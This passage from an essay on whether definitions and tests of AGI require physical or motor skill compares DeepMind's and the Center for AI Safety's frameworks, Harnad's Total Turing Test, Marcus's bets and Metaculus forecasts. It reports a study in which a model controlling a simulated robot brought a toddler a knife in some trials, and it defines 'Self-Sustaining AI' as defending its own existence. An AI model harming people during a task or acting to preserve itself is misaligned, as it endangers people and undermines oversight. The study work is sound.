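Burnell and colleagues don't answer this directly, and their text supports either answer. They say a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit" the abilities in their taxonomy, which include motor control. They also write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But they think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for artificial systems, and they add in a footnote on perception that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They attach no such footnote to generation, so it's unclear whether they would make the same allowance for a system without a body.

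How much motor control matters depends largely on how the scores are calculated. The framework compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, one faculty at a time, but Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty. The generation faculty has four parts, for text, audio, actions and thoughts, and motor control is one of three kinds of action. If the four parts were weighted equally, and the three kinds of action were too, motor control would make up 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of the generation score.

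If the median person scores 50 on every part, a system that can't move and scores zero on motor control, but 60 on everything else, averages 55 and beats the median. Burnell and colleagues concede that testing a system's internal thoughts may be impossible. If thoughts are left out, motor control makes up a ninth of the faculty, and the same system still averages about 53.

Burnell and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, which a system without motor control might fail. Even if it did everything else perfectly, it could score at most about 92 out of 100 on generation. Whether that is enough depends on how well the best people score. If the system also needed a minimum score on each ability, it would fail at any percentile.

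Someone would also have to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate it as a whole, with its tools and modules, because isolating the core model is becoming impractical. A model would then fail the motor tests on its own but might pass them once an engineer connected it to a robot arm, even though the model hadn't changed. They recognize the general problem and compare it to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They also want people and AI systems to do each task under the same conditions, but they don't explain what this would mean for a person with hands and an AI with a gripper.

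These questions are still mostly theoretical, because DeepMind has not made motor tests a priority. When Burnell and colleagues launched the framework, they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that most lacked them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest had no track for generation, which includes motor control.

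### The Center for AI Safety's AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists developed largely through factor analysis. They give many people many different tests and look for results that rise and fall together, which may reflect a single underlying ability. More than a century of this work produced a hierarchy that divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into narrow ones, such as scanning a complicated scene. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten components from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%.

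| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
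| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave scores only for these two models, but later models have closed some of the gaps that kept GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI challenge among the problems that their reasoning score represents. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

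Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering could probably close all the remaining gaps except continual learning, which needs a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the essay saying that newer models had made him more confident. Slow progress in robotics is no reason to doubt this forecast, because a system can score 100% without controlling a robot.

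### Is motor control a mental ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind itself rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Turing had similarly separated intellectual from physical capacities.

Motor skill depends on how movement is controlled, not just on the quality of the actuator. The brain controls movement, so a stroke can leave someone unable to use an arm whose muscles are healthy. A pianist's fingers stay much the same through ten years of practice, and most of what changes is in the brain. Two robots with identical hardware can differ enormously in skill if different software controls them. Researchers who want to measure the mind have good reason to ignore the robot's hand, but the software that moves the hand is part of what they set out to measure.

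Hendrycks and colleagues already make this distinction for sight. Visual processing is worth a tenth of the score, and it tests how the system interprets an image it is given, not the camera that took it. Researchers could test touch in the same way, by giving a system recordings from pressure sensors and asking whether an object was slipping. Speaking is a motor skill for people, yet the auditory score includes three points for the AI's voice, partly for sounding natural and not robotic.

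Hendrycks and colleagues mention kinesthetic abilities, which involve moving the body, in their discussion of limitations, and associate them with alternatives such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. They may have left movement out because their own theory has no place for it, but that would not show that movement isn't mental, because factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests in the data called on. If psychologists mostly set written puzzles, the analysis won't find an ability to handle objects, however much of the brain that ability uses.

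Some of their tests are closely related to movement. One question asks which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, so a system gets credit for knowing the right movement without having to make it. Another asks whether the events in a video are physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance on a similar benchmark in 2025, and that researchers such as Yann LeCun think a real understanding of the physical world may need more fundamental advances. This understanding would also be useful to a robot, so progress on the score could help robotics. But visual reasoning, which includes the zipper question, is worth only two points, and a system could earn neither and still pass Khoja's 95% threshold.

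One of the tests Hendrycks and colleagues include does require movement. "Pointer fluency", in the speed category, measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse. Their example is to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. The test is worth one point out of a hundred, and GPT-5 scored zero.

They could defend this test, and the exclusion of robots, by pointing to the hardware. A virtual mouse works equally well for every system, but robot hands vary a great deal. When a robot drops an egg, the score doesn't show whether the software misjudged the grip or the fingers were too stiff. Better parts can also make the control problem easier. A soft fingertip molds to the egg, so a mediocre controller may manage, while a hard fingertip requires precise control. A motor score could therefore rise when someone bought better hands, and the system's mind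 would seem to have improved.

This is a good reason to design robot tests carefully, but researchers can still measure control by holding the hardware constant. They could have every AI control the same simulated hand, much as the pointer test gives every AI a virtual mouse. They could also have people control a real robot remotely (teleoperation) and compare the AI with them on the same machine. If people succeed at a task 90% of the time and the AI succeeds 40% of the time, the robot's hands are not the main reason the AI fails. However, simulators simplify what happens when objects touch, and people who control a robot remotely lose much of their sense of touch, which could make the human standard too easy to beat.

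The speed score weakens the hardware argument. The Center for AI Safety gives speed as much weight as mathematics, though an AI's speed depends heavily on the chips that run it, and leaves out motor control, which also depends partly on hardware. DeepMind's definition includes motor control. Burnell and colleagues don't make speed a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it everywhere.

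| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a body or robot | Part of generation | Left out |
| Controlling a computer | Part of generation | Pointer test, worth 1% |
| Touch | Potentially useful, but undeveloped | Left out |
| Speed | Worth measuring, but not a faculty | Worth 10% |
| Knowing how objects behave | Part of memory and problem solving | Part of general knowledge and visual processing |

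The exclusion also affects whether a system without a body can ever be AGI. If motor control were an eleventh ability with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 52%. A system with no motor control but perfect scores on the other ten abilities would score about 91%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that totals can hide a crucial weakness, since a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

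Even if motor control is mental, it may not belong in a measure of general intelligence. Few people would call a gymnast cleverer than a clumsy physicist. There is also some evidence that the brain keeps practical skill separate from other knowledge. Burnell and colleagues note that in humans, the ability to learn skills through practice can be independent of the ability to learn facts. This separation supports leaving motor skill out of the measure, but it also weakens the case that robotics follows from cognition, because an AI might likewise acquire much knowledge and little skill.

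However, the human brain may be a poor guide to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between many AI capabilities and the amount of computing power used in initial training. If skill at controlling robots also rises with computing power, it could improve alongside reasoning, even though the two are partly separate in people.

### Replacement AI

Besides AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues define six other kinds of powerful AI. One is "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people and so makes human labor economically obsolete. They explicitly include physical tasks in this definition, unlike in their definition of AGI.

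This is a much higher bar than OpenAI's charter sets, because the AI has to do almost all tasks rather than most, and has to be cheaper as well as better. A robot that cleaned hotel rooms perfectly but cost twice as much as a human cleaner would count towards the charter's definition but not towards Replacement AI. A long delay between AGI and Replacement AI would therefore not prove that physical skill was hard to achieve, since expensive motors could also cause the delay.

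Because Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, they can leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI without taking a position on whether robotics follows from cognition. They don't estimate how long Replacement AI will take to arrive after AGI, so the terms suit both someone who expects capable robots within a year of AGI and someone who expects to wait until 2070. Having both terms also makes readers less likely to assume that AGI will replace factory workers.

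Physical skill could also matter for some of the other categories. "Recursive AI" can do all AI research and development without people, so it is the natural candidate to do robotics research too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could lead to superintelligence, but they also define superintelligence by cognitive performance, so a superintelligent system could still need people to replace its broken hard drives. "Self-Sustaining AI" has to operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. The definition doesn't mention robots, but the system will need them unless it can pay or persuade people to maintain its data centers.

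## Tests that require a body

A system could score 100% on the Center for AI Safety's measure without handling a physical object. Some researchers think no test of general intelligence should allow this. A few of them believe words mean nothing to a system that has never dealt with the things they refer to. Others find completing a task in a stranger's kitchen more convincing evidence of general intelligence than passing an exam.

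### Harnad's Total Turing Test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the psychologist Stevan Harnad proposed a harder version of Turing's game. Turing's machine only has to hold a typed conversation. Harnad objected that people can do much more, such as recognize, handle and describe real objects. The candidate in his Total Turing Test is therefore a robot that has to do everything people can do "in the real world of objects and people". It may look like a machine, but people must be unable to tell its performance from a human's.

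Harnad's test is much stricter than the definitions from OpenAI, DeepMind or the Center for AI Safety. A robot that cooked excellent meals but couldn't learn to ride a bicycle would fail. Harnad made the test this strict because he was asking whether a machine has a mind, not whether it is useful. He compared partial tests to laws of motion that apply only to some motions of some objects. Anyone can invent any number of such laws, and most of them will be wrong about other motions and objects.

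Harnad's main argument is that some words have to get their meaning from something other than words. Someone who tries to learn a language using only a dictionary in that language will go from one meaningless string of symbols to another. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem, and he thinks the solution is sensorimotor contact, which means sensing things and acting on them. A robot's word "apple" has a meaning if the robot can pick out apples and do the right things with them.

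Not every word has to be learned through direct contact with what it refers to. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) describes how he and his coworkers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the words it defines. They found that the smallest set of words from which a reader could work out all the others contains about 1,000. Harnad thinks people learn far more words than this through direct contact, partly because redundancy makes the system more robust.

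Even so, this argument supports having a body more than it supports being skilled with one. Harnad's example is a castaway who has to learn by trial and error which mushrooms on an island are edible. The castaway needs eyes, a nose and some way to find out when a guess was wrong, but needs little dexterity. Similarly, a slow robot with a crude gripper could learn what a thousand words refer to and still cook very badly.

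Harnad also doubted in 1991 that a machine could pass even Turing's typed test without robotic abilities. He pointed out that many species can act in the world without language, but he knew of none that had language without being able to act. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" from hearsay. Language models have since done a great deal of this. Harnad admits that ChatGPT surprised him, but he still denies that it understands anything, because it lacks sensorimotor grounding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* takes the milder view that understanding comes in degrees and that models combining language with images have a shallow kind. The argument now matters less for definitions of AGI, because most of them concern what a system can do.

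Another of Harnad's arguments bears on whether robotics follows from cognition. The philosopher John Searle had imagined himself following a computer's rules for answering Chinese messages. He could do everything the computer did without understanding Chinese, so he concluded that the computer needn't understand it either. Harnad pointed out that this argument doesn't work for a robot that sees. To do everything the robot does, Searle would have to look at the objects himself in place of its cameras, and then he *would* see them. Harnad took this as a hint that sensing and moving may be "not just a matter of adding some simple peripheral modules" to a program that does the thinking. If he's right, engineers can't build a mind first and attach it to a robot afterwards.

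Larry Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the whirlwind*, found Harnad's case for the robotic version of the Turing test unconvincing. Harnad also held that nobody has any evidence of consciousness apart from their own private experience, so no behavior can make it even probable that a machine thinks. If so, it is hard to see why adding physical tasks such as cooking to a test of conversation should help. Harnad held that people give one another the benefit of the doubt based on behavior, and that a robot that behaves like a person deserves the same. The dispute matters less for AGI, because a test with a robot is good evidence of what the robot can do.

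### Making coffee, holding a job and earning a degree

The coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home, requires much less than Harnad's test. Vending machines make coffee without any intelligence, so the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar home. The machine has to guess which cupboard holds the coffee, work out how the coffee maker opens, and notice if the filters have run out. It also has to tear open a bag, scoop the grounds without spilling them, and carry a full jug. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) interpret the test as showing that language alone is not enough for intelligence and that people adapt well to new environments.

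If a robot fails to make coffee, the failure alone doesn't show whether the machine lacked reasoning or dexterity. To find out, a tester could let the AI see through camera glasses worn by a person who has never made coffee, and have it instruct that person through an earpiece. If the person makes a decent pot of coffee and the robot can't, the AI's reasoning is good enough, and the problem is either its control of the robot or the robot itself.

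The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote him, systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". Nilsson did not use the term AGI, but Goldfeder and colleagues see the same idea in OpenAI's charter. His sentence does not include the word "most", so an AI has no obvious way to pass on office work alone. Dingel and Neiman estimated that people can do 37% of US jobs from home. If that is right, an AI without a body would fail at roughly the other 63%.

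The physical part of the employment test varies with the job. A roofer needs balance and a strong grip, while an electrician looking for a fault mostly needs to reason about what is behind the wall. The test also covers only paid work, so cooking dinner counts in a restaurant but, oddly, not at home.

In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a robot has to enroll at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. This mainly tests learning and reasoning. The robot has to find the lecture hall, read the board and take part in seminars, but it isn't graded on how gracefully it moves. How much dexterity it needs depends on the subject. A chemistry student has to handle glassware and a dental student has to drill teeth, while a robot that studied mathematics or took its courses online would hardly need a body.

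### Marcus's bets about AGI

In 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a bet. Marcus named five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- explain what is going on in a movie
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
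- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe the cooking task as a tribute to Wozniak's coffee test. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa liked the bet enough to match Marcus's stake.

According to The Next Web (2022), Marcus ordered the list from the tasks most people find easiest to those that require great expertise, so cooking came before programming and proofs. AI has not progressed in this order. AGI Society reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had used Astra to formalize and verify a new proof about the equations of fluid flow, which is close to the last task on the list.

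A reader of Marcus's post objected that the prediction about cooking could come true merely because AGI arrived before any sufficiently dexterous robot. Marcus avoided this problem in a later bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They drew ten tasks from bets that Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, leaving out any that required physical action, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus explains that they didn't want the bet to depend on "unpredictable advances in hardware", and that Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

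Neither reason implies that physical skill is irrelevant to general intelligence. What Brundage happens to follow has nothing to do with it. The worry about hardware is sensible for a bet, but they could have met it without dropping the kitchen, for example by letting the AI control any robot with which a human operator can already cook a meal. (Metaculus, a forecasting site, kept a physical task in one of its AGI questions, the assembly of a model car.)

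The omission matters because the list is now used as a test of AGI as well as the terms of a bet. Marcus and Brundage specified that completing at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to the tasks in his response when Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society includes them among its tests of general intelligence. An AI could therefore meet the criteria published by Marcus, a prominent skeptic, without being able to do a simple physical task such as boiling an egg.

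### LeCun's complaint about "cognitive tasks"

DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, call this definition inconsistent because it claims to be general but considers only humans and seems to leave out physical tasks like locomotion. Their own list of what an average educated person can do includes locomotion and fine motor skills.

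Goldfeder and colleagues would also reject a definition of AGI that covered every human task, including physical ones, because they don't think human intelligence is general. Evolution made people good at what helped them survive. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Hassabis and Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The complaint about locomotion doesn't depend on who is right, since both sides accept that people can walk, and it isn't a demand that AGI include robots.

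Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do things people can't. Growing food and building houses are surely important, so a system that could only learn office work would presumably not qualify. But they would measure a system by how quickly it adapts to a new task, so a robot that broke its first ten eggs and none afterwards would do well. This fits one version of the assumption that robotics follows from cognition, in which a general system learns physical skills quickly, though they don't promise that any particular system will.

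Part of their argument suggests that robots will need AI of their own. They expect specialized systems to beat general ones, because a system that spreads its resources over many unrelated tasks has less for each. So far, this has not clearly happened in robotics. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which Astra handled objects better than the leading models built specifically to control robots. Specialized models may still do better eventually, especially if they get more training data.

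### The real world as a test

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires embodiment and that a robot is the most convincing way to demonstrate AGI. They go further than LeCun, who they note says little or nothing about needing a body in his work on AI that models the world.

The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because their definition of embodiment includes acting in a virtual environment. In one of their examples, a system planning a route can't tell whether the route is feasible unless it understands such things as headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. Another example is judging whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, which they say ultimately rests on people having eaten similar bananas without harm. But this only shows that someone needed a body, not that the AI does, because it can read what those people wrote.

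Tan and Jaiswal consider the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics rather than AGI. They reply that the same argument could exclude vision and language too, leaving only abstract reasoning, and that decades of early AI research showed how badly this oversimplifies the problem. That is a good answer to someone who wants to define the mind, but it is less effective against someone who cares about remote work, since a remote worker needs vision and language but doesn't have to carry anything.

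They have a better case when it comes to demonstration. The real world is unpredictable, keeps changing while a system thinks, and doesn't allow restarts. Tan and Jaiswal predicted that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced by an AI until it had operated a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. Greg Brockman and Huang did not wait for such a demonstration, but both had products to sell.

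In a recent experiment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the results show that a model can give the right answer about a situation in writing and then misjudge the same situation when it has to act.

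### People who cannot move

The main reply to all these tests is that people with severe paralysis can be intelligent, so general intelligence can't require dexterity. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) propose a "Helen-Hawking model of AGI", named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed by motor neuron disease. Their AGI would match human cognition but not human senses or dexterity. It would still need to interact with the world, and they suggest a screen, keyboard and mouse for this.

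Keller is a poor example, and her case, if anything, supports Harnad. She could walk, handle things and feel them, and she learned what words meant when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

Stephen Hawking is a better counterexample, since he kept doing physics for decades after he lost the use of his hands. But he had grown up with a working body, so Harnad could say that Hawking's words already had their meanings. In 1991 Harnad anticipated a similar objection, that blind people have minds too. He replied that researchers should model the normal case first, and that a mind that survives the loss of one sense might not survive the loss of all of them. He also allowed that robotic abilities might be latent, meaning present but unused.

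Many paralyzed people have latent abilities of this kind. In 2011, a woman who had been paralyzed by a stroke almost 15 years earlier used a brain implant to control a robot arm and drink coffee with it. She had lacked a connection to working muscles. An AI connected to a good robot has the equivalent of working muscles, so if it still can't pick up a cup after plenty of practice, it lacks something she had. Paralysis therefore shows that an intelligent system can lack a body, but not that it can remain clumsy once it has one.

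However, damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, can leave a person permanently unable to move smoothly and accurately, even if their muscles are healthy. Few people would say that this person is no longer generally intelligent, so the argument from disability also applies to a test that requires only the capacity to learn physical skills.

Excluding motor skill from a definition of AGI because some intelligent people lack it would justify excluding almost every other ability too. Some people can't form new memories, do arithmetic or speak, and few of us would deny that they are intelligent. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues give memory and mathematics large shares of their AGI score. Their definition, like most others, describes what people can typically do, not the minimum someone needs to count as intelligent. Anyone who excludes motor skill on these grounds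 should explain why they include memory.

The argument also doesn't settle how soon capable robots would follow. An AI with latent physical skill, like the woman with the implant, would only need a good robot, but a better robot wouldn't help much if the AI is more like the person with cerebellar damage. Voss and Jovanović expect AGIs to be "excellent tool users", and a robot arm is a tool, so their AGI may need more physical skill than its name suggests.

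Astra seems to have some latent physical skill. Williams reports that Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. After five iterations, the painting was surprisingly good. This is a single demonstration by an OpenAI employee, and small errors matter less when painting than when handling a jug of boiling water.

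### Astra's results on physical tests

In its September 2026 review, AGI Society set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, including the coffee, robot student and employment tests and Turing's game. For Turing's game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The scores it highlighted for Astra itself came from mathematics, computer use, programming, professional tasks, difficult exam questions and unfamiliar virtual environments. None of these involved a physical task, and AGI Society noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

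AGI Society also lists benchmarks for other kinds of AI, such as robots that work in varied surroundings and Waymo's self-driving cars. In discussing a proof by another OpenAI model, it warns that Astra cannot necessarily do everything that several systems can do collectively. Likewise, a Waymo car's safety record is no evidence that Astra can drive. The scores that AGI Society highlights do not show whether Astra would pass the coffee test.

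A new test called Robots' Last Exam provides some more direct evidence. On November 28, its organizers released the first ten scenarios, all based on real workplaces. The tasks include making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier, so the test resembles a small version of the employment test that includes the coffee test. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that newer versions of Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable both scored zero on handling objects. This doesn't contradict the studies in which Astra beat specialized robot models, because even the best robot model may still be much worse at making coffee than an inexperienced human worker.

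## Forecasts that include physical tasks: Metaculus and the survey of AI researchers

Forecasters have to turn a definition of AGI into resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecasting question. A phrase like "economically valuable work" is too loose for this, because people who have committed to a date will argue about anything it leaves open. On Metaculus, where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy, about 1,800 people have forecast when "weakly general" AI will arrive, and about 1,900 have forecast when "general" AI will. Only general AI has to control a robot, so the gap between the two forecasts looks like an estimate of how long physical skill will take to catch up with cognition. In a large survey, AI researchers also estimated when AI will be able to fold laundry and wire a house, and we can compare those dates with their estimates for writing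 novels and proving theorems.

### The criteria for weakly general and general AI

To count as weakly general on Metaculus, an AI has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a chatbot contest that no longer takes place
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
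- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

None of this requires a robot. The video game comes closest to a physical skill, since the player has to time jumps, but an AI can play it with the standard controls.

Some of these criteria are awkward for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, the AI must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Language models are trained on much of the internet, which surely contains more than ten, so a model could fail this criterion because of its training data.

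The criteria for general AI are harder. The AI has to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask it and can exchange images and audio files with it as well as text
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car, or an equivalent model, from instructions that a person could read
- answer questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% accuracy in every subject and 90% on average
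- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, on its first try.

A single unified system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough to talk about its own work, for example by naming the parts of the car while assembling them. A company couldn't meet the criteria by packaging a chatbot, an exam-taking program and an assembly robot together.

This rule excludes one way robotics could follow from cognition. If an AI did the robotics research and designed a separate program to build the car, the AI and the program would be two systems. Astra fits the rule better, because it can itself specify the positions of a robot's gripper. The rule is harder to apply if a general model plans each step and leaves the movements to a robot foundation model, a large network trained on many robots and tasks. Nearly all software has separate parts, so whoever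 resolves the question will have to decide how much separation the rule allows.

### What does building a model Ferrari test?

At 1:8 scale the car is a little over half a meter long. The robot has to match the drawings in the instructions to the parts in front of it, pick up small pieces without dropping them, and fit them together in the right order.

It also tests whether the robot can recover from mistakes. Suppose the job takes 500 actions and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't correct mistakes, it will build a flawless car in about 0.7% of its attempts (0.99<sup>500</sup>). If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate per action rises to 99.9%, and it will build a flawless car about 61% of the time. A robot that drops screws fairly often but always looks for them could therefore do better than one that drops fewer but never checks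 its work.

However, one successful demonstration is enough, and the criteria don't limit the number of attempts. A laboratory whose robot succeeded on average once in 150 attempts would have about a 63% chance of assembling at least one perfect car in 150 attempts. That many attempts would be expensive, but a well-funded company could afford them. The first success might therefore come from a robot too unreliable to be trusted with other assembly work.

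The task has no limit on time or cost either, so Astra's long pauses between movements wouldn't matter. The developers can choose whichever robot hands, room, lighting and bench suit the job, whereas the coffee test would send the robot into a stranger's kitchen. A robot could pass by building the Ferrari over three weeks in a laboratory and still be useless to a car factory or a family.

No robot is known to have built this model, or a comparable one, from its instructions. The newer versions of Astra and Claude Fable that scored zero on handling objects in Robots' Last Exam seem far from doing so, although a tidy bench is an easier setting than a busy café. Once a robot can build the car, it may still be some time before anyone demonstrates it, because there is little commercial reason to automate the assembly of such models.

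### A gap of 38 months

In mid-2026, before OpenAI released Astra, the median forecasts were September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. The table also includes an October 2025 forecast for a Turing test question that doesn't involve a robot.

| Question | Physical task | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | None | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
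| General AI | Model car | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Long adversarial Turing test | None | May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 |

The medians for weakly general and general AI are 38 months apart, but that gap is very uncertain. It is only 18 months at the early ends of the two ranges and almost seven years at the late ends. Forecasters seem to have thought that the harder criteria might add little time but could plausibly add a great deal.

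These forecasts also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, almost ten months later than the mid-year figure. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the prediction from early 2020, but that date passed without anyone meeting the criteria. For general AI, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. It was still 2032 or 2033 in early 2026, then moved about two years earlier within months.

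The 38 months may include delays unrelated to robotics, because the general AI question also has a much harder Turing test and different exam and programming criteria. For example, a machine might need an extra year to fool determined judges for two hours. The gap could also look too small, because the date for weakly general AI will be later than the technology requires if nobody runs a suitable chatbot contest or if developers keep training models on too many SAT papers.

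Adding criteria can also delay the median forecast, even when no single criterion is expected to take longer than the others. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of passing the adversarial Turing test by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance of building the car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%. Her median date for both would be when each had a chance of about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. That date would be later than her median for the Turing test alone, even though she does not expect robots to lag behind conversation.

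This effect would be smaller if she thought that robotics follows from cognition, because she would then expect the same general progress to produce both achievements at similar times. If she were certain they would arrive together, adding the car would not change her median.

### A Turing test without the robot

Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, wrote one that partly controls for these differences. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022) involves a conversation much like the one in the general AI criteria, but leaves out the model car task. Its median forecast in October 2025 was May 10, 2029. The median for general AI was 2033 a few months earlier and 2032 or 2033 a few months later, so forecasters apparently expected three or four years between the hard Turing test and general AI.

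In those years, AI has to meet the requirements for the exam questions, the programming problems, the single system and the car. The best models were already near the exam and programming thresholds in 2025, so the car probably accounts for most of the delay. This is better evidence than the 38 months that forecasters expect robotics to lag, because the Turing tests are so similar.

The comparison is still rough. Only 175 people had answered Barnett's question, and they may have been unusually optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The forecasts also need to come from about the same time. Comparing the Turing test forecast from October 2025 with the general AI forecast from mid-2026 gives a gap of 18 months, but only because the general AI forecast had moved in the meantime.

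Even forecasts of Turing tests don't agree closely. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which also involves long interviews with the machine. Forecasters gave an AI an 85% chance of passing before 2030, but the forecast for the long adversarial test implied a 75% chance by October 2033. Forecasts for two typed tests can therefore differ by about as much as the robotics delay one is trying to measure.

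Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market, treats passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test as AGI and refers to Barnett's question for possible criteria. It includes no robotic task, so its forecast can't be compared directly with Metaculus's forecast for general AI, which also depends on a robot building a car.

### "Every task" and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 survey. The 2,778 researchers who answered had all recently published at one of six leading conferences or journals.

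The survey asks about high-level machine intelligence rather than AGI. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which plainly includes plumbing and nursing. The blogger Zvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that the definition covers "all tasks, period", not just intellectual ones. The only exception is for aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being eligible for a jury. The definition is stricter than the Center for AI Safety's definition of Replacement AI, which only has to do *almost* all tasks.

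Grace and colleagues asked other participants about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". A country that chose to keep its human bus drivers could therefore still have reached full automation, provided machines could replace them.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
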